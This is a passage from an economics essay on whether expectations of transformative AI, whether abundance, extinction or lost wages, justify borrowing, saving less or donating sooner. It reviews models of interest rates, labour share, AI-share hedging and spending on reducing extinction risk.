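Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give a more detailed example of high expected growth with little effect on the safe interest rate. They start with investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. Assuming that the companies expect at least to break even, they calculate that the boom must raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7.

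In their model, another boom of the same size has about a 4 percent chance of arriving each year after 2030. They derive this probability from stock market valuations. A 4 percent chance of a gain of about 170 percent gives expected growth of 6.8 percent a year, first in the AI sector and then in the whole economy as that sector comes to dominate it.

These are the safe interest rates they calculate for an economy in which the AI sector has already taken over:

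| Risk aversion | Rate without AI booms | Rate with AI booms | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3.77% | 4.79% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.47% | 3.75% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 |

At a risk aversion of 3, the value the paper emphasises, the rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If the AI sector stays at its 2030 size, the rate rises by 0.2 to 0.6 points at the same risk aversion, depending on how many booms have happened by then.

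Comparing 7 percent growth with a half-point rise in the interest rate is a little misleading. For the interest rate calculation, Wachter and Wachter assume that each boom multiplies consumption by about 1.9, not 2.7, which adds about 3.7 points to expected annual growth. They acknowledge that this understates the long-run effect on consumption. However, using 2.7 in their formula makes the interest rate rise by less, about 0.4 points at a risk aversion of 3.

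This is because a boom arrives in only one year out of 25 on average. If the extra 3.7 points of growth were guaranteed, the safe rate would rise by about 3.7 points. But when the growth depends on rare booms, someone who strongly dislikes risk plans mainly for the years without one, when there is no new wealth to repay debt with.

This result depends on separating people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to have much more consumption in one period than in another. In the borrowing rule, η measures both. Kimball and Weil (2009) separate the two attitudes in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*. Wachter and Wachter also separate them, keeping the reluctance to have uneven consumption at the level that η = 1 implies and varying only the dislike of risk.

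If one number measured both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time, and its value were 3, the same booms would raise the safe rate by about 3.5 points instead of half a point. The booms can only make people richer, and under the ordinary borrowing rule a higher η makes money in a rich future matter less. So people must mind risk much more than uneven consumption over time for the small rise in the table to be good evidence against borrowing. Wachter and Wachter warn that economists do not yet understand well how risks affect interest rates, and that most models fail in some respect.

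The model also includes ordinary economic disasters, which can happen whether or not there is AI. Each year there is a 3.6 percent chance that consumption falls by about 14 percent. At a risk aversion of 3, this risk lowers the safe rate by about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the AI booms raise it. Extinction with the same annual probability would raise the rate by about 3.7 points.

### The stagnation test

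Chow and colleagues tested whether a disappointing future would overturn their result by adding a chance that growth falls to zero and stays there. With a 20 percent chance of this by 2053, which they consider higher than realistic, the prospect of AI still raises the 30-year interest rate by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in the main case.

The possibility of stagnation gives people some reason to keep saving, because they would not be much richer when the loan falls due. But a long loan still looks cheap as long as transformative AI has a good chance of arriving within 30 years, so a few stagnant futures may not be enough to defeat the argument for borrowing.

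The test leaves out falls in income. When growth stops, consumption stays level, so a dollar in a stagnant future is worth no more than a dollar today. The test also keeps η at 1, so even a household whose income halved would value an extra dollar only twice as much.

The same model can include a fall in income. If 10 percentage points of probability move from the futures in which transformative AI never arrives and the economy grows normally to one in which consumption in 2053 is half what it is today, the 30-year rate is about 4.2 percent with η = 1. That is lower than the 5.9 percent in the main case but still 1.4 percentage points above the rate with no prospect of AI, so the case for borrowing is weaker but still holds.

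With η = 2, the model gives a 30-year rate of 4.7 percent without AI and 8.0 percent with it, so raising η at first strengthens the case for borrowing. Adding the 10 percent chance of halved consumption reverses the result, lowering the rate to 3.4 percent, below the 4.7 percent without AI.

Ten percent may be too high. If η is 1, a chance of halved consumption of about 24 percent would cancel the whole effect of AI on the 30-year rate. That threshold falls to about 11 percent if η is 1.5 and 6 percent if η is 2. A person deciding whether to take out a long loan because of AI needs to estimate the chance of halved consumption as well as the chances of abundance and doom.

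## Will the people who borrow share in the abundance?

People repay loans out of their own income, and AI could make the average person ten times richer without doing the same for a particular borrower. In the earlier examples, abundance raised the household's own income tenfold. A 10 percent chance of losing half its income was enough to make that household turn down an interest-free loan, and a worker could lose that much even during an AI boom.

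### Rising output and falling wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers earn 64 in wages, and 36 goes to people who own capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the shares that give a claim on them. AI then takes over much of the work, doubling output to 200 and cutting the workers' share to 20 percent. Average income doubles, but total wages fall by more than a third, from 64 to 40, and the owners receive the other 160.

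With η = 2, an extra dollar is now worth about 2.6 times as much to a worker as before, and about a twentieth as much to an owner. A debt of 10 used to equal 16 percent of a worker's annual wages and now equals 25 percent.

Wages rise only if output grows by a larger factor than the workers' share of it shrinks. If the share fell from 64 percent to 6.4 percent, output would have to grow more than tenfold for wages to rise.

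Earlier machines tended to raise wages in the long run because firms needed people to work with the machines. A delivery firm that buys more vans needs more drivers, and competition for drivers raises their pay. If the vans drive themselves, the firm can keep adding vans without hiring anyone. Economists would then say that capital and labour have gone from gross complements to gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, follow the standard view that the two have been complements until now, and expect sufficiently advanced AI to make them substitutes. Rich people would then receive a growing share of income as they save and invest.

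### A race to own AI

If AI is going to earn the wages, people have a reason to own as much of it as they can before it arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a model around this motive. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour at once, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. How much of this AI labour a household controls depends on how much capital it owns on that day:

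household's AI labour, compared with the average = (household's capital / average capital)^λ

This simplified version assumes that everyone else owns the average amount of capital. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. In the main case λ is 1, so a household with half the average capital gets half the average amount of AI labour. With λ = 2 it gets a quarter, and with λ = 4 about 6 percent. A household with no capital gets no AI labour in any of these cases, and it has also lost its wages.

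The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less. Each household therefore saves to get ahead of the others. Because the households in the model start out identical and make the same choices, none gets ahead, and they all consume less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

Maresca calculates interest rates for two sets of forecasts, one based on Ajeya Cotra's and one on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gives AI a higher chance of arriving in the next few years:

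| Forecast | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, with race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

In the "no race" columns λ is 0, so every household gets the same amount of AI labour regardless of wealth. This version is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. Most of the increase in the one-year rate comes from raising λ from 0 to 1, which makes a household's AI labour depend on its wealth. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one or two more percentage points.

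More saving usually lowers interest rates, and in this model it lowers the return capital earns from production. But a household that lends gives up the AI labour it could have secured by buying capital, so it will lend only at a high rate. If the rate were low, households would borrow as much as they could to buy capital, because the formula allocates AI labour according to the capital they own, regardless of their debts. The interest rate has to rise until borrowing for this purpose is no longer worthwhile.

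In Maresca's model, people start out saving about 80 percent of what the economy produces, although someone who saw interest rates of 10 or 16 percent might conclude that they expect to be rich and are spending freely. Without the race, they would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years.

Someone who believed this model and could borrow at 3 percent should take the loan but invest the money in capital. Most real households consume nearly all their income, so they would first cut their spending. Maresca acknowledges that saving 80 percent is extreme, and expects borrowing limits and differences in people's beliefs to dampen the response. The formula for dividing up AI labour is an assumption, and Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would produce such a division.

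### Fast growth with interest rates near zero

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches nearly the opposite result. In its abstract, quoted earlier and reprinted by Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

The main difference is who can buy shares. In the 2026 model, some people live on their wages and have no access to risky investments. They expect AI to make their work less valuable, so they save in what Maresca calls a "desperate bid" to protect their purchasing power, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their extra savings go into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down. The gains from AI go to the people who own shares.

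When the formula r = ρ + δ + ηg is applied to an individual, g is the growth of that person's own consumption, so the same interest rate can be cheap for an owner and expensive for a worker. Suppose pure time preference (ρ) is 1 percent, extinction hazard (δ) is 0.5 percent and η is 1.5. An owner whose consumption grows at 11 percent a year, as fast as the economy, breaks even at an interest rate of 18 percent. A worker whose consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year breaks even at zero. If both can borrow at 3 percent, only the owner should.

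Maresca considers the two papers compatible and describes them as the two ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. Most real households fall between the two models. Ordinary American workers can buy index funds, unlike the workers in the 2026 model, but few own much stock. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that the richest 10 percent of US households hold almost 90 percent of the country's stocks and mutual funds. Horwich also quotes Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, who doubts that many people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. Because share ownership is so concentrated, many people may be right not to make that connection.

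However, workers can't tell from a low safe rate alone whether they are heading for hardship. Andrews and Farboodi discuss Maresca's mechanism as a possible reason why bond yields fall after new AI models come out, but they also describe one proposed by the economist Ricardo Caballero. In his account, the gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, and their extra savings push interest rates down. Most people's consumption could still be rising in that case, and a low-interest loan could be a good deal for workers too.

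### AI shares as a hedge

If AI might shift income from households to shareholders, a household could protect itself by buying shares. *Hedging the Singularity* examines how well this would work. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote its preface and supplied an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents generated most of the rest. Chen notes that one of its formal results, about when investors would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the results used here don't depend on it.

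In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25 percent. Dividends on publicly traded AI shares rise to 3.2 times their former level, and those on other shares to 1.2 times, so AI shares pay the most when the household needs the money.

Publicly traded AI shares are only a partial hedge, because much of the gain goes to owners of private AI capital, which the household can't buy. This capital includes founders' stakes, shares in companies that have not gone public, and companies that don't exist yet. The hedge is also expensive. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, investors in the model pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The difference is smaller when extinction is more likely, because shares can't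 protect anyone if humanity dies out.

Owning shares can also change whether a household should borrow. The household in the earlier example had a 10 percent chance of losing half its income and should have refused an interest-free loan. If it already owned shares that would pay 30 if it lost that income and nothing otherwise, it could consume 80 after the loss instead of 50. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth about 1.6 to it instead of 4, and the break-even interest rate would rise from slightly below zero to about 32 percent.

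A household could also borrow to buy the shares. Suppose the same household owns no shares and borrows 10 interest-free. If it spends the money now, the loan is as bad for it as losing about 2.5 today. Suppose instead that it puts the 10 into AI shares. These rise to 32 if AI halves the household's income or makes it rich, and fall to 5 if nothing changes. The loan is then as good for the household as a gift of about 3.

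That result is easily reversed. If there were an even chance that the shares also fell to 5 when the household lost half its income, the loan would again make it worse off, by the equivalent of about 1. For example, public AI companies could replace workers but still lose out to private rivals. Buying the shares with savings avoids the additional risk that a lender demands repayment after prices fall.

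### Would savings matter after AGI?

The case for owning capital seems strongest if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people now do for pay. People with money could then buy as much AI labor as they could afford, while most others would have nothing to sell. Trammell and Patel conclude that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with much of the wealth going to the descendants of today's most patient AI investors. Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, covers why inheritance would matter far more after automation and why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones.

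Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) questions the essay's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a worldwide progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Whether these claims hold depends partly on how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital.

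Extreme inequality would make debts hard to repay only if it left people without capital poor. A former worker who receives a public income of ten times their old wage could easily pay off a mortgage, even if the owners of AI were a million times richer.

If growth were fast enough, a government could prevent that poverty by taxing a small share of output. Suppose workers earn 64 out of a total output of 100 before AI takes over all the work, and half of every tax dollar is wasted. Replacing the lost wages then requires 128 in tax, which is 85 percent of output if AI has raised output to 150, but only 13 percent if it has raised it to 1,000. *Hedging the Singularity* also argues that even very wasteful transfers can work under explosive growth, because there is so much to share.

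A government that can afford the transfers may not make them. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, which would be disappearing, and workers could no longer pressure governments by striking. A country whose people own little AI capital would also have much less to tax, however rich the world became.

On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter." He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will have enough income to buy whatever they want, and better medical care than anyone can get today, so savings will no longer affect how well people live (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Saving for Retirement Would Be Irrelevant in 10-20 Years* makes clear that the advice depends on Musk's other predictions coming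 true.

In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, the economist Allison Schrager replies that people would need savings in most possible futures. If AI turns out like railroads or electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2 percent a year, share prices would rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful and cures cancer, people will have more years of retirement to pay for, and human carers will probably cost more. If AI disappoints, share prices could fall and take years to recover, so people would need savings then too. Schrager concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says this should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

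Schrager doesn't fully answer Musk, because none of these futures includes the unlimited income that Musk describes. The borrowing rule can include it. Suppose someone consumes 100 a year now and would have 50 a year in retirement without savings. At a real return of 2 percent, a dollar saved today grows to $1.49 in 20 years. With η = 2, each of those dollars is worth four times as much to the retiree as a dollar is today, so the saved dollar is worth 5.9 times as much as a dollar spent now. If extinction or Musk's abundance comes before retirement, the saved dollar is worth little or nothing.

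This person should stop saving only if those two outcomes together are more than 83 percent likely. With η = 1, the threshold is about 66 percent. By itself, a 5 percent chance of extinction lowers the value of the saved dollar only from 5.9 to 5.6. Schrager is therefore right that a small chance of extinction should not determine a retirement plan, though it does justify saving slightly less.

Many people have little saved. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Someone in that position who followed Musk's advice could face a layoff with no savings, perhaps years before any abundance arrives.

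### New goods and longer lives

The objection about new products applies even to people who do become rich. AI might give them better things to buy, so another dollar could stay valuable to them.

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming. Economic growth can mean more of the same goods, or it can mean goods that nobody could buy before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People might therefore want to save more, which would lower interest rates.

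For better versions of existing goods, the argument works only if η is below 1. Let x be the number of dollars a person spends and q the quality that each dollar buys, so that wellbeing depends on q times x. The value of one more dollar is then

q × (qx)^(−η) = q^(1−η) × x^(−η)

If quality rises tenfold and spending stays the same, the value of another dollar is multiplied by 10^(1−η). It more than triples if η is 0.5 and doesn't change if η is 1. It falls to about a third if η is 1.5, which is Groom and Maddison's estimate, and to a tenth if η is 2. The value falls when η is above 1 because, although each dollar buys more, the person already enjoys so much that the extra matters less.

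Entirely new goods could have a larger effect, because people haven't yet had any of them. A household whose income has risen from 100 to 1,000 might spend 900 on a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Repaying a debt out of the remaining 100 would hurt as much as it does today. If the treatment cost 50, the household would have 950 left and would barely notice the repayment.

Trammell, whose work on new products is one source of this objection, doesn't think it defeats the argument that expected riches raise interest rates. Trammell thinks new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility a good deal without reversing it, and expects the same in an AI boom, as would most investors who foresaw one. If Trammell is right, the objection is a reason to be less confident when inferring beliefs about AI from interest rates, but low rates are still some evidence that investors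 don't expect AGI soon.

Longer lives are the most plausible exception, though much depends on the price of the treatment. More years to pay for would not by themselves change much for someone ten times richer. If that wealth had to last twice as long, consumption would still be five times today's level, and with η = 2 another dollar would be worth 0.04 instead of 0.01. The extra years matter more in Schrager's example, where people live longer without becoming vastly richer.

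The original household faced a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 20 percent chance of tenfold income and a 70 percent chance of no change, and its break-even interest rate was 42 percent over the whole period. If new goods made an extra dollar in the rich future worth a third as much to the household as an extra dollar today, that rate would fall to about 30 percent. If they made it worth just as much as today, the rate would fall to 11 percent, and the chance of extinction would be the household's only reason to borrow.

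## What changes if spending can make extinction less likely?

The formula r = ρ + δ + ηg treats the extinction hazard δ as fixed. Someone who expects AI doom and can do nothing about it has good reason to enjoy their money sooner. But money or effort may be able to remove some of the risk. In that case, a person who spends everything on holidays gives up some chance of survival, so the same forecast can be a reason to consume less.

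### When prevention is worth its price

Suppose a society has an income of y this year. It spends x on prevention and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If W is all the wellbeing people will enjoy later if humanity survives, the society should choose x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × W

One more unit of prevention costs u'(c), the wellbeing people would have got from consuming it. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ'(x), which is a positive number because δ falls as x rises. The society should keep spending until the cost equals the benefit:

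u'(c) = −δ'(x) × W

Jones (2025) uses this condition in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* to make an estimate for the United States. Dividing W by u'(c) gives the value of survival in years of today's consumption. If survival is worth 50 years of consumption, spending 1 percent of a year's consumption on prevention breaks even when it cuts the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, because 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01.

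The value of spending on safety depends on how much the next dollar lowers the risk of extinction, which may have little to do with how large the risk is. Suppose one person thinks a safety programme would lower the risk from 20 percent to 19.9 percent, and another thinks the same programme would lower it from 2 percent to 1 percent. The first person has the stronger reason to borrow for a holiday, because they think extinction is more likely, but the second should be willing to pay about ten times as much for the programme.

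Effective prevention also weakens the doom argument for borrowing. If it cuts the risk of extinction from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the break-even interest rate falls by half a percentage point.

### Riches make survival worth more

Under the borrowing rule, expected abundance is a reason to consume more now. But if spending can make extinction less likely, expected abundance is also a reason to consume less now and spend more on prevention, because people who will be rich if they survive have more to lose. How much more depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

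Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 a year, or six times the average person's annual consumption. To include the value of being alive, Jones adds a constant ū to the usual formula for wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η), or ū + ln c when η = 1

If today's consumption counts as 1 and a year of life is worth 6, then ū is 7 when η = 2 and 6 when η = 1. At ten times today's consumption, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/10 = 6.9 in the first case and 6 + ln 10 = 8.3 in the second. The same calculation gives the other values here, all in years of today's consumption:

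| Consumption compared with today | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| A hundred times | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.99 |
| Upper limit | none | 8 | 7 |

With η = 2, becoming ten times richer raises the value of a year of life by only 15 percent but makes repaying a dollar 99 percent less painful. Someone who uses a high η to argue that debts will be easy to repay therefore can't also claim that future wealth makes survival far more valuable.

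Longer lives, by contrast, would make survival more valuable at any η. If AI doubled the number of years people could expect to live, survival would be worth up to twice as much, depending on how heavily people discount distant years.

### How much risk is abundance worth?

Jones uses these values to ask when a society should adopt a risky AI at all. In one version of the model, the AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the moment people start using it. Without it, 1 percent of people die each year, and the society discounts the future by a further 1 percent a year. These are the highest chances of extinction it should accept:

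| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η = 2, even unlimited consumption hardly changes the answer, but halving the death rate changes it a great deal because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

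In a simpler version, each year of using the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1 percent chance of losing that year then offsets the benefit of 10 percent growth. With η = 1, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With η = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the society should never start using the AI.

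Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and get a much stricter answer. With η = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and a jump in growth from 1.75 to 30 percent, they find society should accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. With η = 1, the limit is 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent limit depends on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life has no value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same growth and discount rates give a limit of about 16 percent. A society that valued life at this lower level would still have good reason to pay to reduce the risk before going ahead.

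### A budget for prevention

In the main case of the 2025 paper, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. With η = 2 and no weight on future generations, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

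The recommendation falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or prevention hardly worked. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones puts the right amount at no less than 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

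These budgets look too large for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values survival at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for ageing and discounting, so lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only 0.4 years of consumption. The March 2025 draft appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

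With all ten years of cost included, the same equation gives optimal spending of zero for a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A large budget therefore makes sense for someone who accepts those estimates or thinks prevention is much cheaper than Jones assumes.

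Prevention could well be cheaper than Jones assumes, since the figure for its effectiveness is a guess. One percent of a year's GDP is about $850 per person. At $10 million a life, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first $850 per person would lower the risk by less than half that amount.

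Growiec and Prettner calculate the most that society would pay to remove a risk completely. With η = 1, it would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high partly because consumption in this example grows by 30 percent a year, so losing seven-eighths of it sets people back only about seven years. With Jones's value of life, society would still give up 80 percent.

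They contrast such numbers with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". The field has grown since then. Willingness to pay also sets only an upper limit on the budget, because a society willing to give up most of its income for safety might still have no way to buy it.

### Borrowing for safety

Even when prevention is worth buying, it may not be worth borrowing for. A household can pay for it by consuming less today or by taking out a loan, and it should use whichever hurts less. But each cut in consumption makes the next one more painful, so buying prevention makes some borrowing more attractive.

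The household with a 10 percent chance of losing half its income should have refused an interest-free loan. Suppose it now gives 10 of its income of 100 to safety research. With η = 2, it should take an interest-free loan for about 4 of that 10 and cut its consumption by the other 6. This loan, unlike one for a holiday, funds research that makes repayment slightly more likely.

However, the gift does too little for the household's own survival to justify it. Suppose $100 billion of safety work would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A gift of $1,000 would then lower it by one in ten billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to the giver and about $340,000 to the 340 million people in the United States together. A household that cares only about itself should therefore treat the risk as fixed, but a donor or a government acting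 for everyone should take into account that spending can lower it.

AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each company may think slowing down by itself would achieve little because the others would race ahead anyway. Jones suggests taxing AI chips as one way to fund safety research.

### Impatient and patient philanthropy

At a real return of 5 percent, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century. Trammell's case for patient philanthropy is that waiting lets a fund grow this way, provided that humanity and the fund both survive.

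Chow and colleagues give the opposite advice to donors who expect AI soon. They present impatient philanthropy as a correction to donors' financial planning and do not ask donors to rethink how they choose causes.

For a donor who funds AI safety, the deadline is the arrival of the AI that decides the outcome, good or bad. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and that research does as much good next year as now if it hasn't arrived. A dollar invested for a year at 5 percent is worth 1.05 × 0.9, or about 95 cents, of research today. The donor should give now, and could justify borrowing at up to 11 percent if the repayment would come out of later safety grants. With a 3 percent yearly chance of arrival, the invested dollar is worth about $1.02, so waiting is slightly better.

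Donors to other causes can reason the same way. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, feels pushed by both extremes to give to global health soon, because by 2040 either the donor will be dead or nobody will need much help. This is the household argument with the recipients' needs in place of the donor's, and it has the same gap: if AI makes rich countries richer and leaves poor ones behind, a dollar of aid could matter as much in 2040 as it does today.

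In 2026, donors' advisers disagreed publicly and widely about how much to give away soon. The philosopher Will MacAskill wants large donors to invest most of their money until AI is improving very rapidly. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that distributes grants, recommends 30 to 50 percent in its response, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*.

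MacAskill expects investments in AI to earn very high returns, and AI workers to make each grant go further later. Manifund replies that other donors own AI shares too. In its example, a donor's $1 billion is half of all the philanthropic funding available this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' wealth will have grown as well, and the $10 billion will be 1 percent of a trillion-dollar total.

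That argument has some merit, but it assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding. If extra research stays valuable no matter how much others fund, $10 billion later could still achieve more than $1 billion now. Manifund also has an interest in the answer, since it suggests its own grant programme as a place to send $100 million.

Neither side of that dispute proposes debt. The spending rates in an older model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, are also far too low to require it. If there is an even chance of human-level AI within about ten years, the recommended rate is 5 percent of the available funds each year for the first decade. If the even chance comes only around 2050, the recommended rate peaks at 3 percent. These rates are modest even though the model assumes that money turns into research immediately.

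Research needs people, and Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about 400 working on AI alignment in 2022. Doubling the money in a field that small can raise salaries without doubling the work. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, treats the same shortage as a reason to spend sooner. Researchers take time to train and organisations take years to earn trust, so money that arrives in 2028 can't buy what it could have bought in 2026.

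The essay suggests that employees of the AI company Anthropic, whose wealth is largely in company shares, borrow against their future giving. According to the essay, AI fortunes will bring a wave of donations, but much of it may arrive too late. The essay also describes existing funders as slow, with good projects often waiting three to six months for a decision. A small donor who can decide in a week might therefore do more good with a borrowed dollar than a large foundation could with its own.

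If the forecast is wrong, repaying the loan leaves less money for later work. A donor who borrows $1 million at a real rate of 5 percent and repays it after 20 years owes about $2.65 million. The early million must therefore do more good than $2.65 million of grants would have done 20 years later. Loans secured on AI shares add another risk, because the shares could lose much of their value in a disappointing decade for AI while the debt stays the same. The donor would then have to repay out of income or sell the shares at a bad price.

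### Playing to your outs

A card player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if an ace is coming, which players call "playing to your outs". Some critics apply this idea to extinction. They argue that if humanity ends, it won't matter what anyone did with their money, so people should plan for the futures in which humanity survives. In those futures borrowers have to repay their loans with interest, so the doom argument for borrowing no longer applies.

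The objection is correct about invested money, such as the shopkeeper's loan for equipment. It fails for consumption because people enjoy this year's dinners whether or not anyone is alive next year, whereas a card game pays out only at the end.

Still, the gain in enjoyment from spending early can be small. Take someone who can afford to consume $50,000 a year for 50 years, and who learns of a 50 percent chance that humanity will end in five years. With η = 1 and no interest, the best plan is to consume about $91,000 a year for five years and $45,000 a year after that. This benefits the person only as much as consuming 3 percent more every year would. Interest on the loan would reduce the benefit.

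The card player's advice is useful for prevention. A donor's money changes nothing if AI would be safe anyway, or if no amount of research could make it safe. Suppose a donor gives the first possibility a 70 percent chance and the second 20 percent. The donor should then choose the grants that would help most in the remaining 10 percent of cases, where AI's safety depends on how much good work people do beforehand.

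That includes asking when the work would have to be ready. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that work aimed at an early deadline can still be useful if AI arrives later, because it builds a research community that can move on to other problems. A loan has no such second use, so a donor who borrows to the limit for a 2028 deadline may have nothing left to give if the decisive year turns out to be 2035.

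## Do lenders and savers act on these forecasts?

A donor who borrows for a 2028 deadline, or a household that expects riches or extinction, gets a bargain only if the lender doesn't share the forecast. When Chow and colleagues first made their argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that transformative AI was decades away, or they might be badly underestimating how soon it would come. Borrowing because of an AI forecast makes sense only for someone who believes the second explanation.

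### What a lender would charge

Suppose a lender would accept a real return of 3 percent from a borrower who is certain to repay. If the lender comes to believe that humanity has a 2 percent chance of ending within the year, the lowest rate they will accept on a one-year loan rises to about 5.1 percent, because 1.03/0.98 = 1.051. A borrower who shares this belief and would otherwise break even at 3 percent now breaks even at about 5.1 percent too, so neither gains from the loan.

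A lender who finds the idea of extinction silly may still worry about lending to someone who expects it, because people who don't expect to repay have little reason to keep the means to do so. If the lender sees a 10 percent chance that the borrower will have spent everything, leaving nothing to recover, the lowest acceptable rate is 14.4 percent. A borrower who explains why the loan looks so attractive may therefore be refused, or offered a rate too high to make it worthwhile.

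Banks also limit how much they lend, usually according to income and collateral. A bank may refuse a mortgage to someone who owns valuable assets but has a small, irregular income. If a borrower defaults, the lender may take their house or part of their wages, and other lenders will charge them more for years. These penalties apply in the middle scenarios, where the borrower may already be poor.

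Short loans carry rollover risk, the danger that the borrower has to replace an old loan with a new one on worse terms. Suppose someone expects lenders to become convinced that explosive growth is coming, and borrows $10,000 for ten years through a series of one-year loans, starting at a real rate of 4 percent. After two years, impressive AI news does convince lenders, and the rate rises to 12 percent. If growth then disappoints but the rate stays high, the borrower owes about $26,800 at the end, compared with $14,800 on a ten-year loan fixed at 4 percent.

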